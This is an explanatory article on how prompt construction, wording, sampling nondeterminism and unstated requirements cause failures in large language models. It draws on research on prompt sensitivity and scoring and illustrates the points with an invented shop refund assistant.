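# Prompt-induced failures in large language models: how prompting choices change output quality and safety

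## What a prompt contains and when it causes a failure

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. Software then picks one piece, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. In the study of failures, the prompt is all the text the model has when this process starts. In everyday use, the word means the question a person types into a chat window, but that question is often a small part of what the model receives. The operator, meaning the company or developer that deploys the model in an application, puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. The operator's software may also add documents, tool descriptions, tool results and all earlier messages in the conversation.

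A model's output depends on everything in the prompt. A prompt-induced failure occurs when a model gives a wrong answer, refuses a harmless request or takes a damaging action because of how somebody wrote or assembled the prompt, and would have done well with a different one. To tell this from a failure that would have happened anyway, one needs to know how a request reaches the model and make a fair comparison.

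### From messages to tokens

Models work on numbers, so a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, spaces) and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. In the encoding that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, the text "2 + 2 = 4." becomes the eight tokens 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, where 17 is the digit 2. Other models split text differently. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 can produce up to about 35% more tokens than its predecessor from the same text. The same prompt may therefore fit within a token limit before the switch and exceed it afterwards.

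Developers usually submit a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. A chat template joins these messages into the single sequence the model needs, inserting control tokens that mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The model depends heavily on these markers. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software omits the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

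The common roles are system, user and assistant. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss adds developer and tool. In this format, the operator's system prompt goes in the "developer" message, while the "system" message holds basic information such as the date and the level of reasoning. The tool role is for the results of tool calls. The roles also determine which instructions take priority in a conflict, in the order system, developer, user, assistant and tool. This order is called the instruction hierarchy.

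Tool use makes the prompt longer. In OpenAI's worked example, the developer message describes some weather functions, and the user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a line of reasoning and a function call with the city as its argument, then stops. The harness, which is the software around the model, runs the function and appends the result as a tool message. It then sends the whole sequence back to the model, which continues from there. This second prompt includes the reasoning and the function call that the model itself wrote.

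A prompt may also contain text that the operator has never seen. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a request to Anthropic's API includes tools, the API builds a system prompt from formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the tool configuration and the operator's own system prompt. Tool descriptions are therefore part of the prompt. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool.

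Some controls are set outside the prompt. On Anthropic's models, the `max_tokens` setting cuts off the output at a given length. The model receives no information about this limit, but it does receive a "task budget" as a running countdown. If an answer breaks off mid-sentence, `max_tokens` is the first setting to check.

### An invented example: the refund assistant

Larkfield Home is an invented online shop with an equally invented refund assistant. The main parts of its prompt are these:

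| Part | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop, as operator | "You are the customer service assistant of Larkfield Home. Be friendly and brief. Follow the refund policy. If the customer has a right to a refund, issue it with the refund tool." |
| Policy document | The shop | "Customers may return unused goods within 30 days for a full refund. We exchange sale goods but do not refund them. A member of staff must approve any refund above $200." |
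| Refund tool | The shop's developers | `issue_refund(order_number, amount)`: "Refunds an order." |
| Order record | The shop's database, through the harness | Goods, price, order date, delivery date, today's date |
| Message | The customer | Whatever the customer types |

The policy sets a 30-day limit but no starting point. The shop's staff have always counted from delivery, but nobody thought to write that down. On 5 April, a customer asks to return an unused lamp that she bought at full price for $60. She ordered it on 1 March and it arrived on 12 March, 24 days ago, so by the staff's rule she should get her money back. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry, but you placed this order 35 days ago and our return period is 30 days, so I can't offer a refund." The arithmetic is correct, and the reply is as friendly and brief as the system prompt requires, but the decision is wrong. On another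 run, the same assistant might count from delivery and issue the refund.

### Why wording matters and repeated runs differ

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \ldots, y_n$ for the tokens of the output. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

For each factor the model computes a score, or logit, $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The most common way to choose among them is temperature sampling. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of drawing token $i$ at temperature $T$:

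$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that chance approaches 100%.

The prompt $x$ appears in every factor, so any word in it can affect any token of the answer. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard models two different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states at the last token, and the model predicts the next token from that state alone. Billions of comparisons on six models turned up no exceptions, though deliberate choices such as quantization (rounding a model's numbers to save memory) can create some. The theorem doesn't establish how large the difference is, so an extra comma may well leave the answer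 unchanged.

Under the sampling formula at temperature 1, a small shift $\delta$ in one token's logit changes that token's probability $P$ by roughly $P(1-P)\,\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$, a token at 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points and a token at 99% by 0.1. This suggests that wording matters most where two continuations are nearly tied. Near-ties are likely when an instruction is ambiguous. In the lamp case, the tie might come where the reply continues with either "you placed this order" or "your lamp arrived". The rest of the reply, including the decision about the money, depends on which phrase the model produces.

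Sampling alone makes repeated runs of a prompt differ, and in practice they can also differ at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the main cause to the way servers batch requests. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". With software that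 fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts were identical, but in a separate speed test generation took 42 seconds with this software and 26 without it.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is significant for token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1, roughly as the $P(1-P)$ rule suggests. How often the variation changes the output text depends on the system. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the older small model gpt-4o-mini produced different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature 0, while llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

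Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's Opus models have rejected any request that sets a non-default temperature, and Anthropic tells developers to leave the setting out for Claude Fable 5.2 as well. According to its migration guide, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models. Anyone who wants to know how often a prompt leads to a failure therefore has to run it many times and count the failures.

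### The counterfactual test

Counting is what makes "the prompt caused it" a claim one can check. Hold the model, its settings and the test cases fixed, change only the piece of prompt under suspicion, and compare how often each version fails. If $r(c)$ is the failure rate with the original wording $c$, and $r(c')$ the rate with an alternative $c'$, the effect of the wording is

$$\Delta = r(c) - r(c')$$

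and the failure is prompt-induced if $\Delta$ is larger than run-to-run variation can explain. In the broad sense of the word the customers' messages are part of the prompt too, so the tester has to specify which part varies. For Larkfield Home, the messages and order records stay as they are and only the policy sentence changes, from "within 30 days" to "within 30 days of delivery".

In the invented shop example, suppose that 100 customers' messages are run ten times each with the old sentence and ten times each with the new one. If the old sentence produces 310 wrong refusals in 1,000 runs and the new one produces 20, $\Delta$ is 29 percentage points. The remaining 20 refusals need some other explanation. A developer who changed a word and retried the lamp case only once could easily have been misled, because if that case fails in 31% of runs, an edit with no effect will appear to fix it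 69% of the time.

Settings are harder to hold fixed than they seem, because defaults can differ between models. Reasoning models, for example, have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that doesn't specify effort runs at medium on that model, whereas it ran at high on Claude Opus 5. A developer who switches between the two without setting effort therefore changes both the model and the effort level, and editing the prompt at the same time adds a third change.

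The test result also depends on which alternative prompt is used for comparison. If a model is poor at counting days, adding a worked example of the date calculation to an unambiguous policy might halve the errors. The test would class those errors as prompt-induced, even though the original text had no flaw. A prompt can also be flawed without causing errors. For example, "within 30 days" is ambiguous even if the model always counts from delivery, as intended. It helps to reserve "prompt defect" for the flaw in the text and "prompt-induced failure" for the measured effect.

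*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts defects into six categories, ties the two more closely together. It defines a defect operationally as "a failure mode observed in a specified deployment context". The context consists of a model family, the room available for the prompt, the decoding settings (such as temperature) and the acceptance criteria. A change in the acceptance criteria alone can determine whether a prompt has a defect. A shop that counted from the order date would accept the reply about the lamp as correct, so the same prompt with the same output would contain no defect.

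Two kinds of check follow from this view. In a prompt-level check, a reviewer reads the prompt to see whether it is clear, consistent, and specifies the output format. A careful colleague could find the missing starting point this way without running the prompt. In a model-level check, the reviewer runs the prompt on the intended model with representative inputs and records how often and how it fails.

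One objection to an operational definition is that a flaw can disappear when a model happens to guess right, then return with the next model. Tian and colleagues accept this, and want the taxonomy versioned and tied to the contexts in which people measured it. Experience with model upgrades supports their view. Developers used to add instructions to verify the work before answering. Anthropic now advises removing them for Claude Opus 5, which checks its work unasked and checks too much if the instructions remain. Reading the prompt alone would not have shown that those instructions were a defect. A colleague's reading is still useful because it catches gaps that today's model happens to fill correctly.

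### Prompt, harness and model

A bad output can also start in the harness or in the model. Suppose Larkfield Home corrects its policy, but the harness shortens long documents and cuts off the final sentence, which requires staff approval for refunds above $200. The assistant then issues a $450 refund on its own. The flaw is in the code, but it affected the model through the prompt, and restoring the sentence would prevent the failure. Other harness failures don't involve the prompt. For example, Claude Opus 5 can return a block of reasoning before its answer, so a program that treats the first block as the answer breaks, and rewording the prompt won't reliably fix it.

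A failure comes from the model when the assembled prompt is complete and clear but the output is wrong under any reasonable wording. If the policy specifies delivery, the record shows 12 March and the assistant still calculates 35 days, the model is the likely cause. The remedy may still lie outside the model. OpenAI notes that describing an output format in the prompt influences gpt-oss but doesn't guarantee that the output will conform, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to enforce the format during sampling.

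The first step in diagnosing a failure is to save the exact text sent to the model and compare it with what the operator meant to send. People often skip this and argue about the system prompt, which may have been fine.

A failure often has several causes. In the ambiguous policy example, the harness might also supply the order date but not the delivery date, and the model might tend to assume rather than ask. The model then refuses the customer with the lamp. A clearer policy might have led the model to ask when the lamp arrived, a delivery date in the record might have led it to count the days correctly, and a model more inclined to ask would have handled both gaps. If each change alone would have prevented the failure, the counterfactual test assigns the whole effect to each of the three, and the shares add up to 300%. The total can exceed 100% because the test measures what a given change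 would have prevented, and several changes can each prevent the same failure.

Real incidents can also have several causes, and the labels for those causes are open to dispute. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to a lower default effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a system-prompt line about length. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) classifies all three as harness problems. If the prompt is everything the model receives, however, the bug and the line about length both changed the prompt, while the lower default effort did not.

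## Prompts that mean the same but give different results

Changing "within 30 days" to "within 30 days of delivery" gave Larkfield Home's assistant new information, but a model's answers can also change when an edit adds none. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), Qin, Wang and colleagues asked a model which of four animals (chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles) does not lay eggs. The model correctly chose dogs when the heading above the options read "Answers", but chose chickens when the heading read "ANSWERS".

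Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results vary across prompts that mean the same thing. Researchers mostly test a handful of edits, shown here with invented text for the refund assistant:

| Edit | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing or separator | "Order date: 1 March" | "Order date - 1 March" |
| Letter case | "Policy" | "POLICY" |
| Synonym | "unused goods" | "unused items" |
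| Sentence structure | "Staff must approve any refund above $200." | "Any refund above $200 must be approved by staff." |
| Order | "refund, exchange or refer to staff" | "exchange, refer to staff or refund" |

The order of few-shot examples, which are solved examples placed before the real question, also affects the output. Replacing words with synonyms is the hardest edit to test fairly, because a legal or medical term may not have a usable synonym the way "goods" does.

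### Measures of sensitivity

Suppose a developer writes the same prompt in five formats, and the model gets 71%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 82% of the test items right. The mean score, 77%, is the expected score for a format picked at random. The worst-case score, 71%, matters most when users write the prompts, since the operator can't choose the format. The spread, the gap between the best and worst score, is 11 points. Consistency is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer in all five formats. It can't be calculated from the five scores, so the developer has to compare the answers item by item.

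Some of that spread may be luck. Imagine that all five formats have a true accuracy of 77% and that the developer tests each on 200 independently drawn items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77 \times 0.23}{200}} \approx 0.030$$

or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lie 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, so chance alone would produce a spread of about 7 points. It would produce 11 or more about 7% of the time. With ten formats the expected chance spread rises to about 9 points, which makes spreads over different numbers of formats hard to compare. Running every format on the same 200 items reduces the noise, because a hard item then lowers all the scores together. Detecting a difference of two or three points still usually takes far more than 200 items.

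Totals can also hide sensitivity. If format A fails on the first 20 of 100 questions and format B fails on the next 20, both score 80% and the spread is zero, yet 40 questions change between right and wrong. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, separates the two effects. The global span is the ordinary spread between the best and worst template (a fixed wording with a slot for each question). The local span is the gap between the best and worst score on each single item, averaged over all items. The interaction fraction is

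$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

In the example with formats A and B, the global span is 0, the local span is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 1. Across four small open models and 11 datasets, Sadrieh found that $\rho$ averaged 54%, so more than half of the item-level variation came from templates that helped on some questions and hurt on others. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, $\rho$ was 15% because a few templates did badly on nearly everything. When $\rho$ is high, searching for the single best format can't remove most of the variation.

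### The early results

The best-known figures were published in 2023 and 2024. Sclar and colleagues built FormatSpread, a method that varies only separators, letter case and spacing. They found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between formats with the same meaning, as Sadrieh recounts, though a typical change of format had a much smaller effect. Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions instead, and evaluated more than 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so a comparison based on one prompt could rank the wrong model first.

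Cao and colleagues measured worst-case performance with RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark that tests a model on several equivalent wordings of each request. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45.48 points apart, and the worst scored 9.38%. The 70-billion-parameter model had a higher mean score than the 7-billion-parameter version, but its scores also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

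Reordering answer options had smaller effects on stronger models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) cites a study by Guan and colleagues in which shuffling the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 2–3%. Adding few-shot examples only partly reduced the loss. According to the review in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the order of few-shot examples often mattered more than their number.

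### Measurements from 2026

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of the effects of synonyms and sentence structure. It tested 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0 on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (free-form answers about clinical cases). A Llama model wrote two sets of variants. In the first, it replaced words with synonyms. In the second, it rearranged the parts of each sentence, which a parser had identified, for example by changing active to passive.

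| Benchmark | Average drop with synonyms | Average drop with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap, F1) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on grammar. The MMLU figure probably overstates this. In their example, the right answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong answer "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of theories, and a psychology student might have trouble with the new versions too, so some of the 7.72 points reflects a harder question. On SQuAD, where the rewriting model had to leave the answer unchanged, the two kinds of edit reduced performance by similar amounts.

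The models' rankings changed less than their scores. The order hardly changed on MMLU, but on SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when words were replaced with synonyms, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th when sentences were restructured. Larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss), but less than smaller ones on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU correlation is partly a floor effect. Llama-3.2-1B started at 25.7%, about what guessing among four options gives, so its score could hardly fall further. The 18 models that started above 60% all lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and the Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters lost nearly the same amount.

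Xie and colleagues took 12,000 instructions, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, and collected answers to all 132,000 prompts from one model, Qwen-plus. Another model, Grok-4-fast, graded the answers from 1 to 100. When an instruction's mean score was high, its scores varied less across variants, and the relationship explained 70% of the variance. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of it follows from capping scores at 100, since eleven answers that average 98 can't differ much. Some variants also go well beyond paraphrase, adding irrelevant background, typing errors or hedges such as "roughly".

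Stable prompts in this study tended to contain technical terms and explicit directions. A program that rewrote prompts in that style reduced variation on coding tasks by 40.7%. One suggested rewrite changes "Check the inputs" to "Validate function parameters". The second version is more specific, so it helps at least partly by adding information missing from the original request.

A changed answer could do the most harm in healthcare, and Alkaeed writes that models which change a diagnosis after rewording "cannot be reliably trusted by clinicians". The measured effects were modest. The study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models on 100 questions from MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99.2% on the original questions to 96.1% after word substitutions and 94.2% after what the study calls syntactic changes. The rate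 for BioBERT, a medical model, fell from 98.1% to 95.7% and 93.4%. On 100 questions, a five-point drop is about five questions. Some edits also changed the meaning. The word substitutions include "stethoscope" for "auscultation" (listening to the body), and the procedure for syntactic changes replaces terms with related ones. In one illustrative case, a reworded description of a patient with chronic lung disease led a model to diagnose fluid in the lungs.

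None of these studies tested a current frontier model. The most recent commercial models tested were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all in the comparison by Kostić and colleagues. Qin and colleagues used open models, as did Sadrieh, whose models had at most 8 billion parameters. These results are a reason to test a new model for prompt sensitivity, but a poor guide to how sensitive it will be.

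### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity arises this way. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, not the answer it would write. One of their templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction starts with "I", so the probabilities of the bare letters poorly indicate which option it would choose. Another method counts shared words, and gives "Fifty years" half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

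They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and scored the answers both with such rules and with an LLM judge, a second model that checks whether the response matches the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. For the four open models, using the judge raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. A rule-based scorer did just as well on mathematics problems, where it could recognise equivalent expressions. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 14 points to 2, so early findings about such models may contain the same scoring artefact.

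This is strong evidence about average scores, but the paper's human check shows more variation on single questions. Annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. The share was only 52% for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Annotator mistakes could explain some of this variation, especially on stories, where annotators agreed least. But they agreed closely on GPQA, and a small model facing questions it can't answer is likely to be choosing between options with nearly equal probabilities, so a change of template could change its answer. Hua and colleagues conclude from the 73% that templates have minimal impact, but a 27% chance that the template changes whether an answer is right is not minimal for a customer with one question.

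Later results support part of the objection. Kostić and colleagues scored SQuAD answers by exact match and with a semantic measure that gives credit for paraphrases. Substituting synonyms lowered the average score across their 23 models by 4.2 points on exact match and 1.8 on the semantic measure. The semantic measure also gives some credit to wrong answers, which shrinks every difference, so exact-match scoring accounts for at most a little over half of the 4.2-point loss.

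Sadrieh found a case where log-likelihood scoring understated how sensitive models were to the template. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller when supplied answers were ranked by probability than when the models had to write the answer themselves. The larger gap doesn't seem to come from bad formatting, which could lower the word-overlap score used for written answers. In the outputs that Sadrieh inspected by hand, the models kept to the requested form. On a two-option reasoning task, they always wrote one of the two options, and the template affected which one.

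Replacing rules with a judge introduces another prompt, the judge's own. A judge may absorb a benchmark's sensitivity to prompt wording, but someone still has to measure the judge's own sensitivity, which is the problem *JudgeSense* (2026) addresses. Hua and colleagues got consistent results with two judge models, but they barely varied the wording of the judging prompt. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reworded judge prompts with almost identical meaning gave verdicts whose agreement ranged from 0.0 to 0.7 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Prompts that were closer in meaning did not agree more. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent prompts, running each 20 times per question so that a single odd verdict wouldn't decide the result. The majority verdict was the same under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini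 and 7 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini, though ten questions is a very small sample.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that write peer reviews, is more reassuring. It compared the effect of paraphrasing prompts with the variation from rerunning the original ones. Across all its metrics on 30 papers, paraphrasing swapped the ranks of only one pair of AI reviewers that the original prompts had clearly separated. The type of judgement probably matters too. Checking an answer against a known reference leaves much less room for interpretation than deciding which of two essays is better, so the objection is most convincing for factual benchmarks.

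The rigid scorer may also be the more relevant one in a deployed application. In an example from Alkaeed, the prompt asks for a data record with a field named "answer". When the prompt's vocabulary changed, the model still made the right diagnosis but named the field "My answer is". A doctor could still understand the reply, but software looking for the "answer" field would find no diagnosis.

### Why wording matters when the meaning stays the same

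Researchers have proposed three main causes, and they are compatible with one another.

The first is tokenization. A typing error, an extra space or a capital letter can split a word into different tokens, which lead to different internal states. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far apart these states are in 11 small models. They write $h_0$ and $h_1$ for the internal states that two equivalent prompts produce at some layer, and $p$ for the probability of the correct next token. For states that are close together, a first-order approximation gives

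$$|\log p(h_1) - \log p(h_0)| \lesssim \lVert \nabla \log p(h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how steeply the log probability changes around $h_0$, and the second is the distance between the states. If their product is tiny, the two prompts must give nearly the same probability. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the limit became too loose to guarantee similar answers.

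A loose limit allows a large difference but doesn't cause one, so Liu and Chu also forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity fell. This confirms that the difference travels through these states, but doesn't explain why they drift apart. Their contrast with image classifiers, which pull similar inputs together, is weaker. They scaled the image model's vectors to length 1 but not the language models', so some of the growth in distance may only mean that the language models' vectors get longer.

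Their comparison of edits fits the tokenization account. Shifting tokens out of their original positions changed the model's internal state more than swapping in a synonym. On open-ended requests to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, typing errors changed it most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases, which leave most tokens intact. Larger models may be less affected. In an earlier study that Alkaeed cites, GPT-4's score on biomedical questions stayed at 0.84 after three character-level errors.

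A second cause is the associations a model has learned between particular wordings or layouts and the text that follows them. These can explain why the order of options or examples matters, which tokenization can't, since the words are the same. Zhao and colleagues (2021) revealed such associations by replacing the question with "N/A", which should leave a neutral model with no reason to favour any answer. The models they studied still favoured the most frequent answer in the few-shot examples, the answers nearest the end, and common words. Moving an example to the end therefore makes a model more likely to give that example's answer.

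The 2026 evidence for learned associations is mostly indirect. Kostić and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms lowered the MMLU scores of 22 of 23 models. If wording only added noise, rewording should have helped about as often as it hurt. The models may have seen the benchmark's original phrasing in training, though awkward synonyms would also lower scores. In nine of the 11 models Liu and Chu tested, the correct token's score varied more with the template than with the question. Qin and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were almost always less sensitive to prompt changes than their base models, and that adding one solved example to the prompt sharply reduced sensitivity. Both findings make sense if a model without such training or an example has to infer from the layout what kind of text it is continuing.

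Qin and colleagues themselves propose a third cause, unstable interactions between words. They take $v$ to be the log odds of the correct answer and measure it with different words masked. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing)$$

which is the effect of having both words beyond the sum of their separate effects. The same idea extends to larger groups. In the question about eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed when "Answers" became "ANSWERS" (from 0.62 to 0.61). The one between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to -0.06, so the combination that had pointed to the right answer stopped doing so.

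They repeated the analysis on 50 open models, with five templates that differed in details such as letter case and separators. When two templates led to different answers, about half of the important interactions reversed sign. Most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. On a scale from 0 (identical interactions) to 2 (all reversed), the models ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Models that scored lower tended to give more consistent answers.

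Within each series, larger models were less sensitive, unlike in the older Llama-2 results. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each token, were more sensitive than comparable dense models, perhaps because changing the template changes which parts process the question. Instruction training, larger size, dense design and few-shot examples all mainly stabilized interactions among a few words, while interactions among many words remained unstable.

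This analysis locates the change more precisely than a flipped answer does, but it may not explain the change. The interactions re-express the model's outputs on masked questions, and they would add up to the original output for any function. An interaction among ten words also combines 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, so small fluctuations can accumulate. This arithmetic may cause some of the instability of large groups of words.

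### Training for prompt independence

If models learn to depend on wording, training might teach them not to. The simplest approach is to show each training example in several templates. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on two Llama and two Qwen base models, using 48 training datasets and 11 test datasets whose tasks did not appear in training. Each dataset had between 4 and 15 human-written templates.

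Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust each parameter. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two templates had gradients in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the templates' gradients cancelled about a fifth of their total size. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, tries to avoid this loss. It computes a separate gradient for each template and discards the smallest 20% of the values. For each remaining parameter, it picks the direction with the larger total gradient, then averages only the values in that direction.

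On the two small models, Prompt-TIES and a variant that discards values at random roughly halved the variation between templates on single questions, though with some loss of accuracy on the smaller Llama model. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh trained only a small set of added parameters to save computing power. Mixing all the templates in random order gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models. More elaborate methods, which penalise a model for giving different outputs or internal states for equivalent prompts, did well on individual models but not consistently.

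Greater consistency doesn't guarantee better answers. Sadrieh picked six questions on which the small Llama model with ordinary training varied most between templates. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but it always got one of those four wrong. The method also did little to improve results with the worst templates. Across all the training methods, the average gap between the best and worst template was still 34% to 57% of a model's average score.

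## Missing requirements, ambiguous requests and leading questions

Training on many templates can make a model less sensitive to wording, but it can't supply information that the prompt leaves out. Larkfield Home's assistant could have given the same answer under every paraphrase of the return policy and still have lacked the information that staff count the 30 days from delivery. A request can mislead a model by omitting a requirement, allowing several readings, or stating a false premise or a preferred answer. The model then gives a plausible response, and the user may be unable to tell that it was a guess.

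### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Underspecification means leaving a requirement out of a prompt while still expecting the output to meet it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, illustrate it with a travel assistant. Its system prompt sets the task and a friendly tone, rules out bookings and instructs the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. When a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July, the model writes a cheerful itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai, which follows the instructions but may or may not mention visas or the July weather. Nothing in the prompt favours including a visa reminder, so whether one appears depends on the model's default behaviour, and a traveller who relies on an itinerary without one could end up stuck at the border.

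Developers usually look for such gaps by trying a prompt, reading a few outputs and adding an instruction for whatever went wrong. They easily miss requirements that apply only sometimes, such as visas. They also miss those that a model rarely breaks, such as avoiding dangerous suggestions, and those that are hard to check by eye, such as keeping the sights close together.

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They used 60 requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. At least one of three annotators had judged each requirement important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task. Scripts and an LLM judge checked the outputs against all 20. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, all now old.

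Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which the models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. The study counts an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of outputs meet it:

| Unstated requirements | Share of cases in which the model guessed them |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |
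| Conditional (apply only in some cases) | 22.9% |

The standard is strict, since a requirement counts as missed even if 95% of outputs meet it. Format requirements, such as opening with a summary, suit many tasks, and models have probably learned them in training. Conditional requirements, such as a weather warning, apply only in special cases, which are harder to anticipate. The figure for developers' prompts suggests that developers often specify what the model would do anyway.

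Models also meet a requirement less consistently when they have to guess it than when the prompt states it. Across prompts that left out the same requirement but stated different others, the rate of meeting it had a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. When Yang and colleagues controlled for conflicts between requirements, the gap widened, with standard deviations of 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Changing the tone instructions in the travel assistant's prompt could therefore make it drop the visa reminder.

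Model updates have a similar effect. Compliance fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements between versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. That was almost twice the share for stated requirements. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who tests only the written instructions would miss such a change.

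Adding every missing requirement to a prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description skimmable while obeying other formatting rules. Compliance also fell where there was no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues attribute these declines to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

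This isn't a reason to leave out an important requirement. Stated requirements can be met at most 100% of the time, so the 22.6-point gap means that unstated ones were met at most 77.4% of the time on average. A requirement in a list of 19 was probably still met more often than one the prompt omitted, but including it reduced compliance with the others in the list.

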